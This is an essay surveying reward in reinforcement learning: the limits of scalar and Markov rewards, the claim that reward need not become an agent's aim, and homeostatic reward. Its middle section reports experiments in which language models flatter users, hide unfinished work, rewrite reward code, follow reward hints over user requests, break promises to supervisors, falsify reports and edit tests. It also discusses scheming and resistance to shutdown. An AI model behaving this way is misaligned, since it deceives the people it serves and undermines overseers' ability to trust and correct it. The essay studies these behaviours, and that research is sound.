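The limits are much weaker if a task is defined as a single way of behaving, or policy. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. They still think a reward should rank the inferior policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. If the task is only to reach an exit quickly, for instance, it doesn't rank an agent that stays where it is above one that walks into a fire.

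### Two objectives and a compromise

Combining several objectives in a weighted sum, as Silver and colleagues suggest, rules out some compromises. Suppose a gardening robot has enough water for one of two beds. Watering only the tomatoes yields 10 kilograms of tomatoes and no beans, and watering only the beans yields 10 kilograms of beans and no tomatoes. A sprinkler reaches both beds but wastes water, so each yields 4 kilograms. Whatever positive weights the two crops are given, the sprinkler scores lower than watering the more heavily weighted crop alone, so a robot maximising the sum would never choose it.

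Let a kilogram of tomatoes be worth w points and a kilogram of beans 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. The options are then worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always worth at least 5, so the sprinkler never wins. If the sprinkler produced 6 kilograms from each bed, it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. A weighted sum can therefore select some compromises, but not those that yield less than a mixture of the extremes. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes this one of its main objections to Silver and colleagues.

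An owner who wants neither bed to fail might judge each summer by the smaller of the two beds' harvests. The three options then score 0, 0 and 4, so the owner would prefer the sprinkler. A defender of scalar reward can reply that this score is also a single number. The owner could wait until autumn and reward the robot with the smaller of the two totals, and a robot that maximised this reward would choose the sprinkler.

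The reply works if the reward can depend on the whole run. Suppose the robot has harvested 3 kilograms of tomatoes and 2 of beans. Another kilogram of beans raises the smaller total and earns a point, while another kilogram of tomatoes earns nothing. If the totals were swapped, the rewards would be too. A Markov reward cannot make this distinction unless the robot's observations include both totals.

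Adding the two totals to the robot's state gives it about 10,000 times as many situations to learn about, if each total can take any whole value from 0 to 100. A reward that depended on every detail of the past would create far more. With ten possible experiences per step, there are 10²⁰ different histories of twenty steps. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

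### Tossing a coin

The robot could also toss a coin each spring and water only the winning bed. Over many summers each bed would yield 5 kilograms on average, more than with the sprinkler, but in any one summer one bed would still yield nothing. Whether the coin toss is an improvement depends on whether the owner takes the smaller yield each summer and then averages, or averages each bed's yield first and then takes the smaller average. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating an agent's objective and treat these two orders of calculation as different objectives.

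| Option | Weighted sum with w = 0.5 | Smaller harvest each summer, then averaged | Average harvest of each bed, then the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes only | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Beans only | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sprinkler | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A reward that depends on the whole summer can express the goal in the third column, but no reward can express the ranking in the last column, even if the agent remembers each summer perfectly. An agent that maximises expected return values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes. If watering only the tomatoes and watering only the beans are equally bad, the agent must rate a coin toss between them as just as bad. An owner who prefers the toss to either option violates the independence axiom.

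Such an owner could have a sensible reason. For example, a charity that ran a hundred gardens and pooled the food might care about average yields. It could restore a single reward by treating all the gardens as one run and rewarding the robots according to the smaller pooled total, but each robot's reward would then depend on what the others did.

Skalse and Abate prove that when a goal combines the average returns from several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum of those returns, assuming the environment's states stay the same. Apart from trivial cases, a Markov reward therefore cannot express the goal of improving whichever objective is doing worst, getting as many objectives as possible to a threshold, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum. A taxi company has the last kind of goal if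 it wants to make as many trips as possible while keeping average energy use below a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints like this can violate both independence and continuity.

A single number can express some kinds of caution about risk but not others. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent chooses between 5 points for certain and a 50% chance of 11. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, but many people would take the 5. A reward equal to the square root of the final total produces this choice, since √5 is about 2.2 and half of √11 is about 1.7. The reward must again depend on the whole run.

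But some attitudes to risk violate independence, and memory cannot fix that. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the Allais paradox. In its usual version, many people prefer a certain £1 million to an 89% chance of £1 million, a 10% chance of £5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but often prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of £1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain £1 million to prefer the 11% chance of £1 million too.

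### Strict priorities and incomparable goals

A designer may want a driverless taxi to put safety before everything else, and so never accept any extra risk of a crash to save time. Suppose the reward is one point for each minute saved and minus a million points for a crash. A short cut that saves a minute but adds a one-in-ten-million chance of a crash gains one point and loses an expected 0.1 points, so the taxi takes it. A larger penalty lowers the extra risk the taxi will accept to save a minute, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

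This kind of priority violates continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, a list of numbers can represent them. The agent compares options by their first numbers and moves to the next only if those are equal, much as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. This is a lexicographic ordering. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives up a high reward because the path to it is more dangerous. From another starting point, where both paths are equally safe, it goes for the reward.

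Few designers would want a strict priority. Every taxi journey carries some risk, so a taxi that put safety first would stay in the depot whenever that was safer than driving. If there were only a few routes, and the designer knew the smallest difference in risk between them, a large enough penalty would also rank them correctly. The theorem matters most for goals that cannot be traded off against each other at any rate.

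Some goals may not have an order of priority. *Three Dogmas* lists three habits of thought in reinforcement learning: studying environments more than agents, treating learning as the search for a final solution, and assuming that reward can express all goals. Abel and colleagues ask for more nuance on the third, without rejecting the hypothesis outright. Their concern is completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice are comparable at all. A stick, for example, can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

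Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose someone cannot choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a musician. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, an extra £100 a year for the doctor would make medicine the better choice. Most people would still be undecided after that raise, which suggests that neither career was better and that they weren't equal. A reward function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

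The person may eventually choose only because time has run out, which weakens a defender's possible reply that the choice reveals a preference. If a designer turned that choice into a reward, the reward would record a preference the person never had, and the agent would apply it consistently to later cases. The reply is stronger for an agent that only needs to act, since any rule for breaking the deadlock will do.

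### Which is the general case?

Silver and colleagues accept that researchers have developed separate methods for problems with several objectives, but they regard these problems as special cases of maximising a single cumulative reward. They argue that a solution to the general problem would solve them too. Vamplew and colleagues treat the single reward as the special case, because a scalar reward is a vector reward with only one entry. A system that can handle any number of rewards can therefore handle one, but a system built for one may be unable to handle several.

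Vamplew and colleagues are right about the format, but Silver and colleagues' claim is about problems. That claim holds for every goal that satisfies the first four axioms, as long as something keeps track of enough of the past. It fails for strict priorities, incomparable values and goals like the charity's, unless someone redefines the run. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof by Miura (2022) that several Markov rewards can express strictly more goals than one can, and add that the extra goals violate at least one of their axioms. Someone who regards the axioms as requirements of rationality will not consider the exclusion of these goals a limitation.

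Vamplew and colleagues' second argument applies even when a weighted sum expresses the goal perfectly. Suppose the gardener values tomatoes at 0.9 points a kilogram and beans at 0.1, so the three options are worth 9, 1 and 4. If the gardener's taste later changes and the weights swap, the values become 1, 9 and 4. A robot that has recorded the two harvests separately can recalculate and switch to beans at once. A robot that has received only the combined score has learned that watering the beans is worth 1 point, and it cannot work out that the value is now 9.

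A single reward can support the same flexibility if the designer plans for it. As with thirst in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, the designer could include the current weights in the robot's observations and train it under many different weights. Vamplew and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest when nobody foresees the change. Even then, the robot with separate scores can adapt only to objectives it already measures. If the gardener also wanted to attract bees, both robots would need a new measurement.

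Vamplew and colleagues also consider whether an agent trained on one reward might develop several internal rewards, as animals did under natural selection. They think this is conceivable but would rather design the separate rewards directly. They also argue that separate rewards would be safer, but that argument doesn't address what one reward can express.

### Expressing a goal and having one

None of these results depends on where a goal came from. Bowling and colleagues apply their axioms first to an agent's own preferences and then to those of a designer who trains a separate agent, and the theorem takes the same form in both cases. A pebble collector's reward function alone would not show whether it had chosen its goal or received it from its owner, because the function could be identical in both cases.

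An agent also does not become autonomous by having a goal that no Markov reward can express. A switch with one bit of memory could make the robot press different buttons in the two rooms, but nobody would call the switch self-directed. The gardening robot that protects its smaller harvest is more sophisticated, but it still follows a rule that its owner chose. Keeping several scores separate may help a system choose better means. The system would support the conflict account only if it also changed the rule or added a score without being told how.

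A single number can even represent a change of goals. Suppose a lawyer gives up the law after twenty years to grow vegetables. A function that assigned values to whole lives could rank this life highest, and the formula for rewards based on whole histories would then give a reward for each day of it. But a biographer who wrote the function afterwards would not have explained why the lawyer changed goals, and a designer who wrote it in advance for an artificial agent would have chosen both goals.

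Even when a reward can express a goal, an agent may not learn to pursue it. Abel and colleagues (2021) deliberately set aside how reward affects learning, and leave to later research whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour. A reward may rank every policy correctly and still give a learner too little guidance to find a good one. The agent's learned motivation may also differ from the reward.

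## What training on reward leaves inside a system

Even if a reward expresses a goal perfectly, a system trained on it may pursue something else, because the reward affects the system's aims only indirectly, by changing its parameters. These are the numbers in a neural network that determine which action the policy picks. Once training ends, the changes to those numbers are all that remains of the reward.

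### One step of learning

Many reinforcement learners, including most language models trained on reward, use policy-gradient methods. The simplest version makes the following change after each action:

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a)

Here θ stands for the parameters, α is the learning rate, R is the reward, and π(a) is the probability the policy assigned to the action it took. The last term, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely.

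Suppose the vacuum cleaner can turn left or right at a doorway, and a single parameter, θ, controls the choice. The probability of turning left is 1 / (1 + e^−θ), which is 0.50 when θ = 0. The gradient of the log-probability of turning left is 1 minus that probability, or 0.5. The cleaner turns left and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, θ rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 (learning rate × reward × gradient), and the probability of turning left next time rises to 0.62. That probability would have been 0.73 after a reward of 2, 0.50 after a reward of 0, and 0.38 after a reward of −1.

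The reward scales the change to the policy, and the learning procedure applies that change from outside. The policy need not receive the reward as an input. A cleaner whose network took in only camera images could learn to turn left without representing points internally. Some other algorithms do use predicted reward to choose actions. For example, AlphaZero's network estimates who will win from a given position, and the program uses those estimates to pick its moves.

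Training steps tend to increase reward even when the policy never observes it. If turning left gives a reward of 1 and turning right gives 0, θ rises by 0.25 on average at the first visit. If both turns give 1, the steps in the two directions cancel out on average. Training therefore favours policies that get more reward, but those policies do not necessarily aim for it.

Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an answer. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that every action in the answer then has the same return. A line of reasoning that contributed nothing to a good answer gets the same credit as the one that solved the problem. The difference between them shows only over many answers.

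### Why reward need not become the aim

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, concluded from this mechanism that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and does not automatically become what the agent wants. He imagines people training a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the updates strengthen the links between seeing rubbish and picking it up. They could strengthen thoughts about the button only if those thoughts were already influencing the robot's actions. Turner adds that nobody would expect a robot that always worked in a blue room to start seeking out blue walls.

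He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A robot that cared about binning rubbish would not be a reward optimiser by this standard. Once it understood how the button worked, it would have a reason not to press it, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish.

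Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a system that aims at reward, just as evolution selected for fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Training on reward also selects for whatever reliably comes with it. If people press the reward button exactly when rubbish lands in the bin, a robot that aims at full bins gets as much reward as one that aims at button presses.

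Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume that the learner explores thoroughly. A real robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner limits his argument to policy-gradient methods of the kind described above, and he expects reward to become a secondary motive in some agents.

### The coin at the end of the level

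*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known demonstration that a trained agent's goal can differ from its reward. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, so it had kept its abilities but was using them for the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

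The reward in CoinRun was correctly specified, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. In the case of the fitness assistant that straps a step tracker to a paint shaker, by contrast, the designer wrote a bad reward. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every CoinRun training level, so no update could favour one goal over the other. The agent was not aiming at reward either, because in the altered levels it ran past the coin that would have earned it.

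The experiment supports Turner's claim that a system trained on reward does not automatically aim for reward. But a small network that plays one video game presumably contains no representation of its own training, so CoinRun provides little evidence about systems that do.

### When aiming at reward earns more

In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that for a system that understands the world well, choosing actions because they will lead to reward tends to work better than trying to complete the task, so training should select for reward-seeking over time.

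Suppose developers train a model on 1,000 programming tasks, and their automatic tests grade 950 correctly but reward a wrong answer on the other 50. A model that always writes the right program scores 950, while one that works out what the tests reward scores 1,000. The two behave identically on the 950 tasks, but on the other 50 the training updates favour the second model. Turner's rubbish robot avoids this problem only because its button is pressed exactly when rubbish goes in the bin, whereas real human and automated graders make mistakes.

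Steven Byrnes replied to Christiano that early in training an agent might come to want to complete the task, to get reward, or both. An agent that already wanted to complete the task and understood its situation might avoid experiences that would make it want reward. Byrnes would soften Turner's claim that agents "won't" maximise reward to "won't necessarily".

Reward-seeking is more likely in a language model than in the rubbish robot. Turner expected an agent to form motives about reward only after it had formed others, such as putting rubbish away. But a language model learns about graders, tests and reinforcement learning from text before it receives its first reward, so it already has thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case.

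Good performance in training doesn't reveal a system's motives, because very different motives can produce it. Redwood Research describes three possibilities. A reward-seeker aims at reward itself, or at something close to it. A schemer has a long-term goal of its own and earns reward so that developers will deploy it. A "kludge" is a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. Training can strengthen reward-seeking on every task, because the same simple aim works on all of them. Scheming also works on every task, but it requires extra reasoning about why reward serves the long-term goal, and that reasoning might weaken if it were never needed in training.

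### Experiments on language models

In an early experiment, Anthropic (2024) reported in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* that language models learned first to flatter users, then to alter a checklist to hide unfinished work, and finally, on rare occasions, to rewrite the code that calculated their reward. Anthropic never trained them in the setting where they could rewrite that code. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) found models manipulating a score field that they could access. In some of its tests, such hidden shortcuts became more common while the normal performance score stayed the same or improved.

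These experiments show what models did, but an agent could rewrite its score because it wanted reward or because it had learned a trick. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) read the reasoning that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote out before acting. They used copies of the model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on tests of that kind. The model also reasoned more about grading and oversight in general on ordinary capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in one setting such remarks became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

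A model can think about reward without acting on it, so *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tested whether copies of o3 would pursue reward over a user's request. The user asked for an odd or even number, while a line of metadata hinted that the other kind would earn reward. The copy from late in training followed the hint more often than the early copy or the released version of o3. It did not follow a similar hint labelled "cost" or "loss", so it was not just responding to the most conspicuous text. It sometimes followed the reward hint even when the prompt stated that this would be misaligned. It could also decode a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable.

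Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, were concerned that a capable model might recognise a hint in the prompt as a test. They changed the model's beliefs instead, in the following steps:

1. Make two copies of the same model.
2. Train the first on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that describe a world where OpenAI's automatic grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.
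3. Train the second on documents that reverse these preferences.
4. Ask both copies to write code, and subtract the second copy's rate of single quotation marks from the first's.

A positive difference means that the model favours the grader's preference. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show a model acting on it, so the copies cannot imitate an example. The documents have to cover both parties because models that learned only one party's preference tended to attribute it to the others too.

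Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, though the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests. They then applied it to four copies of o3 from different stages of training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's tendency to side with the grader increased during training. Its choices between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

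Another of their experiments tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
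|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy could be more or less honest than the other copy, depending on what it believed about the grader. The gap also grew in a second setting, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

Training that rewards cheating appears to have a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two other models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. When the models chose between two ways of building a list, this training increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

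This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks earns reward. But the o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from a schemer.

The results also don't show that o3 was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. In the promise experiment, the copy that cheated for reward also completed its task, so it never had to choose between reward and the task. The number game comes closer to showing this, since the model gave the user the wrong kind of number to earn reward, but it did not do so reliably in every version. Turner was right that reward doesn't automatically become the aim. But the late copy's behaviour suggests that reward can become more than a weak secondary motive, at least on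 some tasks.

Further training can reduce the behaviour without showing whether the motive has changed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that, in the falsified-reports setting, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of cases in the late copy to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have acquired better motives, or it may have stopped writing its reasoning down. In another setting, where the model could falsely claim to have finished an impossible programming task, the share fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

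### Many motives from one reward

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. The same model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation and think about graders when it writes code, in which case reward-seeking is one of several motives it has.

Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea into shard theory. A shard is a motive that forms through past reward and becomes active in particular situations. In the discussion of his essay, Turner says that a system in the early or middle stages of training would consist of "contextually activated heuristics of varying sophistication", with no single overall objective. Redwood Research offers a simple picture of how such motives interact, in which each one votes for the actions it associates with a certain result.

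The vacuum cleaner, whose only reward is for collecting dust, might acquire two motives of this kind. When the dining table is in view, one adds 2 to the score for driving to the table. When the battery is low, the other adds 3 to the score for returning to the charging dock. The formula from the doorway example, with θ as the difference between the two scores, gives a fully charged cleaner that sees the table a probability of 0.88 of driving to it. If the battery is low and the table is still in view, the cleaner goes to the dock with a probability of 0.73. Docking itself brought no reward, but training strengthened the motive to dock because a charged cleaner collected more dust afterwards.

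In its usual surroundings, this cleaner seems to maximise its dust reward. But if someone unplugged the dock, the cleaner would still drive there when its battery ran low, even though it could not recharge. Its tendency to return to the dock comes from training on the dust reward but no longer depends on that reward, much as the CoinRun agent still ran to the end of the level when the coin was not there.

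Direct evidence for shard theory is limited. Turner relies partly on the fact that most people, who presumably learn partly from reward signals in the brain, do not devote their lives to stimulating those signals. Christiano considers this weak evidence because the brain does much else besides learning from reward. The o3 experiments are consistent with a mixture of motives, but they were not designed to test shard theory. A "motive" in this sense can also be as slight as a tendency to close any bracket the model has opened in its code, an example Redwood Research gives. Many such tendencies would not make a system resemble an animal with hunger and thirst.

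### Rewards that come from inside

Motives determine what an agent does, but an agent might also have internal rewards that train it. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of salt. An animal's body regulates how much salt it eats using receptors on the tongue, signals from digestion and detectors in the blood. The benefit of a good diet may come much later, so an immediate taste helps the animal learn faster. Artificial agents could also learn faster with an internal reward for events that tend to precede the external reward.

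The pebble collector shows how large the gain can be. With a discount factor of 0.5, it never builds the cart, because collecting by hand returns 2 and building the cart returns only 0.19. It collects 100 pebbles over 100 steps. If it also receives an internal reward of 1 for each of the five steps it spends building its first cart, the return from building rises to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.19, or about 2.13, so it builds the cart. It then gathers 3 pebbles a step for the remaining 95 steps, a total of 285. The owner wants only pebbles, but gets almost three times as many by also rewarding cart-building. A far-sighted agent would build the cart without the extra reward.

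In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) found this effect in simulations. They separated an agent's reward from the measure of its success, tried many rewards, and recorded how successful the resulting agents were. In one simulated world, success depended only on how often the agent was not hungry, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty. The best reward also favoured not being thirsty, although thirst did not count towards success. The designer's own objective may therefore not be the best reward for a learner with limited time or foresight.

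In that study, the useful reward came from the researchers' search rather than from the agents, much as taste came from natural selection. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent would have to change its own internal structure to develop internal rewards by itself.

### What this means for the two accounts

Training on one reward can leave a system with many motives. This supports the reward account of where motives come from, since designers do not have to supply a separate reward for every motive they want a system to have. But it weakens the idea that a trained system pursues its reward single-mindedly. The calculations about the pebble collector's off switch, for example, apply to an agent that maximises its return. A system with a patchwork of motives might resist shutdown in some situations and not in others.

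These motives give the conflict account only limited support. Motives that lead to different actions can conflict, and Muraven's proposal to build in competing goals may be unnecessary if training produces them anyway. But a drive grows as a need goes unmet, whereas the cleaner's interest in the table can vanish as soon as the cleaner turns away. The conflict account also requires conflicts to change the system's goals. If developers have frozen the network, a conflict between the motives to approach the dock and the table determines where the cleaner goes but changes neither motive. If training continues, the motive whose action collects more dust grows stronger, but the reward causes that change and the conflict only provides the occasion for it.

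On either account, these results do not show that a system chooses its own ends. The CoinRun agent acquired a goal that nobody gave it, which undermines the assumption in Sripada's argument that a trained agent's aims are whatever its reward function specifies. But neither the agent nor its designers chose that goal, which came from where the coin happened to be during training.

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) calls the missing ability self-reflection, which means evaluating one's own aims and changing them as a result. He knew of no tests for it in AI systems. In one o3 transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an example, the model was deciding what to do on a single task, though its reasoning may look like self-reflection. It recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken promise as a failure, considered how the grader would mark an honest refusal, and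 decided to make the promise and break it. The model weighed two standards against each other, but its parameters stayed fixed throughout, so the decision could not change how it would weigh them on the next task.

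## How an agent keeps several needs in balance

Hunger and thirst last until the animal eats or drinks, unlike the vacuum cleaner's interest in the dining table. Through homeostasis, a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar, water and salt within narrow ranges. Each quantity has a set point, the value the body maintains, and a drive grows as the quantity moves away from it. Having several such drives supports the conflict account only if a single reward cannot keep them in balance.

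In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn to do whatever reduces a drive. Later models of homeostasis explained why a hungry animal eats, but not how it learns where to find food. Reinforcement learning explained the learning but took the reward as given. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combined the two by calculating the reward from the state of the body.

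### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin describe the body's state, H, as a list of levels h₁, h₂ and so on, with set points h₁\*, h₂\* and so on. The total drive depends on how far each level is from its set point:

D(H) = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how steeply drive rises. A meal or a drink, K, changes the state from H to H + K, and the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

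r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The drive is simplest to calculate when n = 2 and m = 1, which makes it the sum of the squared deficits. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water. Its drive is 9 + 16 = 25. Eating one unit lowers the drive to 4 + 16 = 20, which gives a reward of 5. Drinking one unit lowers it to 9 + 9 = 18, which gives a reward of 7, so the animal drinks. The table shows its next choices, assuming that it drinks when the two rewards first tie.

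| Energy deficit | Water deficit | Drive | Eating earns | Drinking earns | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 25 | 5 | 7 | Drink |
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 5 | 3 | Eat |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Neither |

After two drinks the animal switches to food, and it keeps alternating until both deficits are gone. It then stops, because another unit of food would put its energy one unit above the set point, raise the drive from 0 to 1 and earn a reward of −1. Unlike the pebble collector, which never has enough pebbles, this animal can have enough food. One scalar reward produces both the switching and the stopping, provided that the animal can sense both levels.

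### What the exponents do

Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with n > m > 1 because the formula then reproduces four patterns in animal behaviour:

- A larger portion is more rewarding, as long as it doesn't overshoot the set point.
- Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal.
- An unrelated need makes food less rewarding.
- Animals prefer a safe option to a risky one with the same average payoff.

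The sum of squares falls outside this range because m = 1, but it still produces three of the patterns. For example, an animal 2 units short of energy gets a reward of 3 from one guaranteed unit of food. If it instead gambles on a coin toss between two units and nothing, it gets a reward of 4 or 0, an average of 2, so it takes the guaranteed unit.

The missing pattern is that one need can reduce the reward for meeting an unrelated one. In the table, eating at an energy deficit of 3 earns 5, however thirsty the animal is. With n = 4 and m = 2, eating would still earn 5 if the animal had no water deficit, but only about 1.9 if it were 4 units short of water. Real animals show this kind of suppression. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

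### Balancing and maximising as one process

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent with this reward maximises its return by keeping its drive as low as possible over time. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drives after each step. For any path that ends at the set points,

return = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the plan with the highest return also has the lowest discounted total of drives. Balancing its needs is therefore the same process as maximising its reward.

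The proof requires a discount factor below 1. Suppose two plans both take the drive from 25 to 0 in two steps, one through 10 and the other through 40. Without discounting, both return 25, because the second plan makes up for its early loss with a larger gain later. With γ = 0.9, the first returns 15 + 0.9 × 10 = 24 and the second returns −15 + 0.9 × 40 = 21. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards, since an animal that didn't might let its body drift into a dangerous state as long as it later recovered.

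That requirement comes from defining reward as a change in drive. If the agent instead lost points equal to its current drive at every step, it would prefer the first plan even without discounting. The change in drive may still be easier to learn from. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) compared several definitions and found that rewards based on the change in drive performed best.

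The equivalence also applies to needs that have not yet arisen. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave animals a signal each day and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The animals' temperature fell clearly on the first day, but the drop disappeared over eight days. The animals had learned to warm up in advance, so their temperature rose above normal when the researchers gave the signal without the ethanol on the ninth day.

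Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to respond before a temperature change, because the early response reduced the total deviation from the set point over the following day. A thermostat would not do this, since it reacts only after the temperature has changed. A reward-maximising agent can thus move away from a set point on purpose to stay closer to it later.

### When balance and reward come apart

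Under the drive formula, a smaller deficit in one need can make up for a larger deficit in another. With the sum of squares, deficits of 5 and 5 are as bad as deficits of 1 and 7, since both give a drive of 50. If any deficit above 6 is fatal, an agent indifferent between these two states is not keeping itself in balance. A higher exponent helps, since with n = 4 and m = 1 the drives are 1,250 and 2,402, and the agent avoids the fatal state.

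No exponent gives one need absolute priority over another, for the same reason that no finite penalty could make the taxi put safety first. But a body's deficits have upper limits and its meals have a minimum size, so a large enough weight on breathing could put air before food in every situation that arises.

The difference in timing between pain and hunger doesn't rule out a single signal for both, contrary to what Vamplew and colleagues argue. Pain needs a response at once, while hunger can wait for hours or days, but a drive that rose steeply with injury and slowly with missed meals would produce the same difference in urgency.

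Weights that change with context cause a different problem. Suppose a designer makes water count three times as much at night as by day, and calculates each reward with the current weight. An agent that lets its water deficit grow from 0 to 2 during the day loses 4 points. Drinking enough at night to remove the deficit earns 3 × 4 = 12. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 8 points every day by letting itself get thirsty, whereas an agent that stayed at the set point would gain nothing. The designer can fix this by including the time of day in the agent's state and subtracting the jump in drive at nightfall, from 4 to 12, from its reward, which cancels the gain. Balancing and maximising coincide only if the reward counts every change in drive, including those caused by changing weights.

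Maximising reward can also fail to keep an agent's needs in balance when the agent misjudges what an outcome does to its body. In another experiment, thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Those that received the water by mouth learned to peck. Those that received it directly into the stomach did not, even though it relieved their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain estimates the fall in drive from taste and other sensations in the mouth. Their proof holds only if those estimates are right on average. Saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, is rewarding because the brain's estimate is wrong.

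During eLife's peer review of the paper, one participant objected that obesity and drug-taking plainly violate homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin can represent overeating by adding a bonus for very tasty food that doesn't depend on need. In the example with squared deficits, if the bonus is 3 points per unit, an animal with no energy deficit gets a reward of −1 + 3 = 2 for one more unit of food and −3 + 3 = 0 for the next. It behaves as if its set point were 1.5 units higher. The bonus reproduces overeating, but it works against balance. The equivalence therefore depends on how reward is defined, and animals may only approximate it.

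### Simulated animals with two nutrients

Keramati and Gutkin tested whether an agent could learn to avoid fatal states without ever reaching one. Their simulated agent started 30 units from its set point with no prior knowledge and could move one unit up or down at each step. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. A random walk rarely goes far in one direction, and whenever the agent returned to a level it had visited before, it had already learned that moving further away brought a loss. This kind of learning protects an agent only if its actions change its body in small steps, so it would not stop an agent from walking off a cliff.

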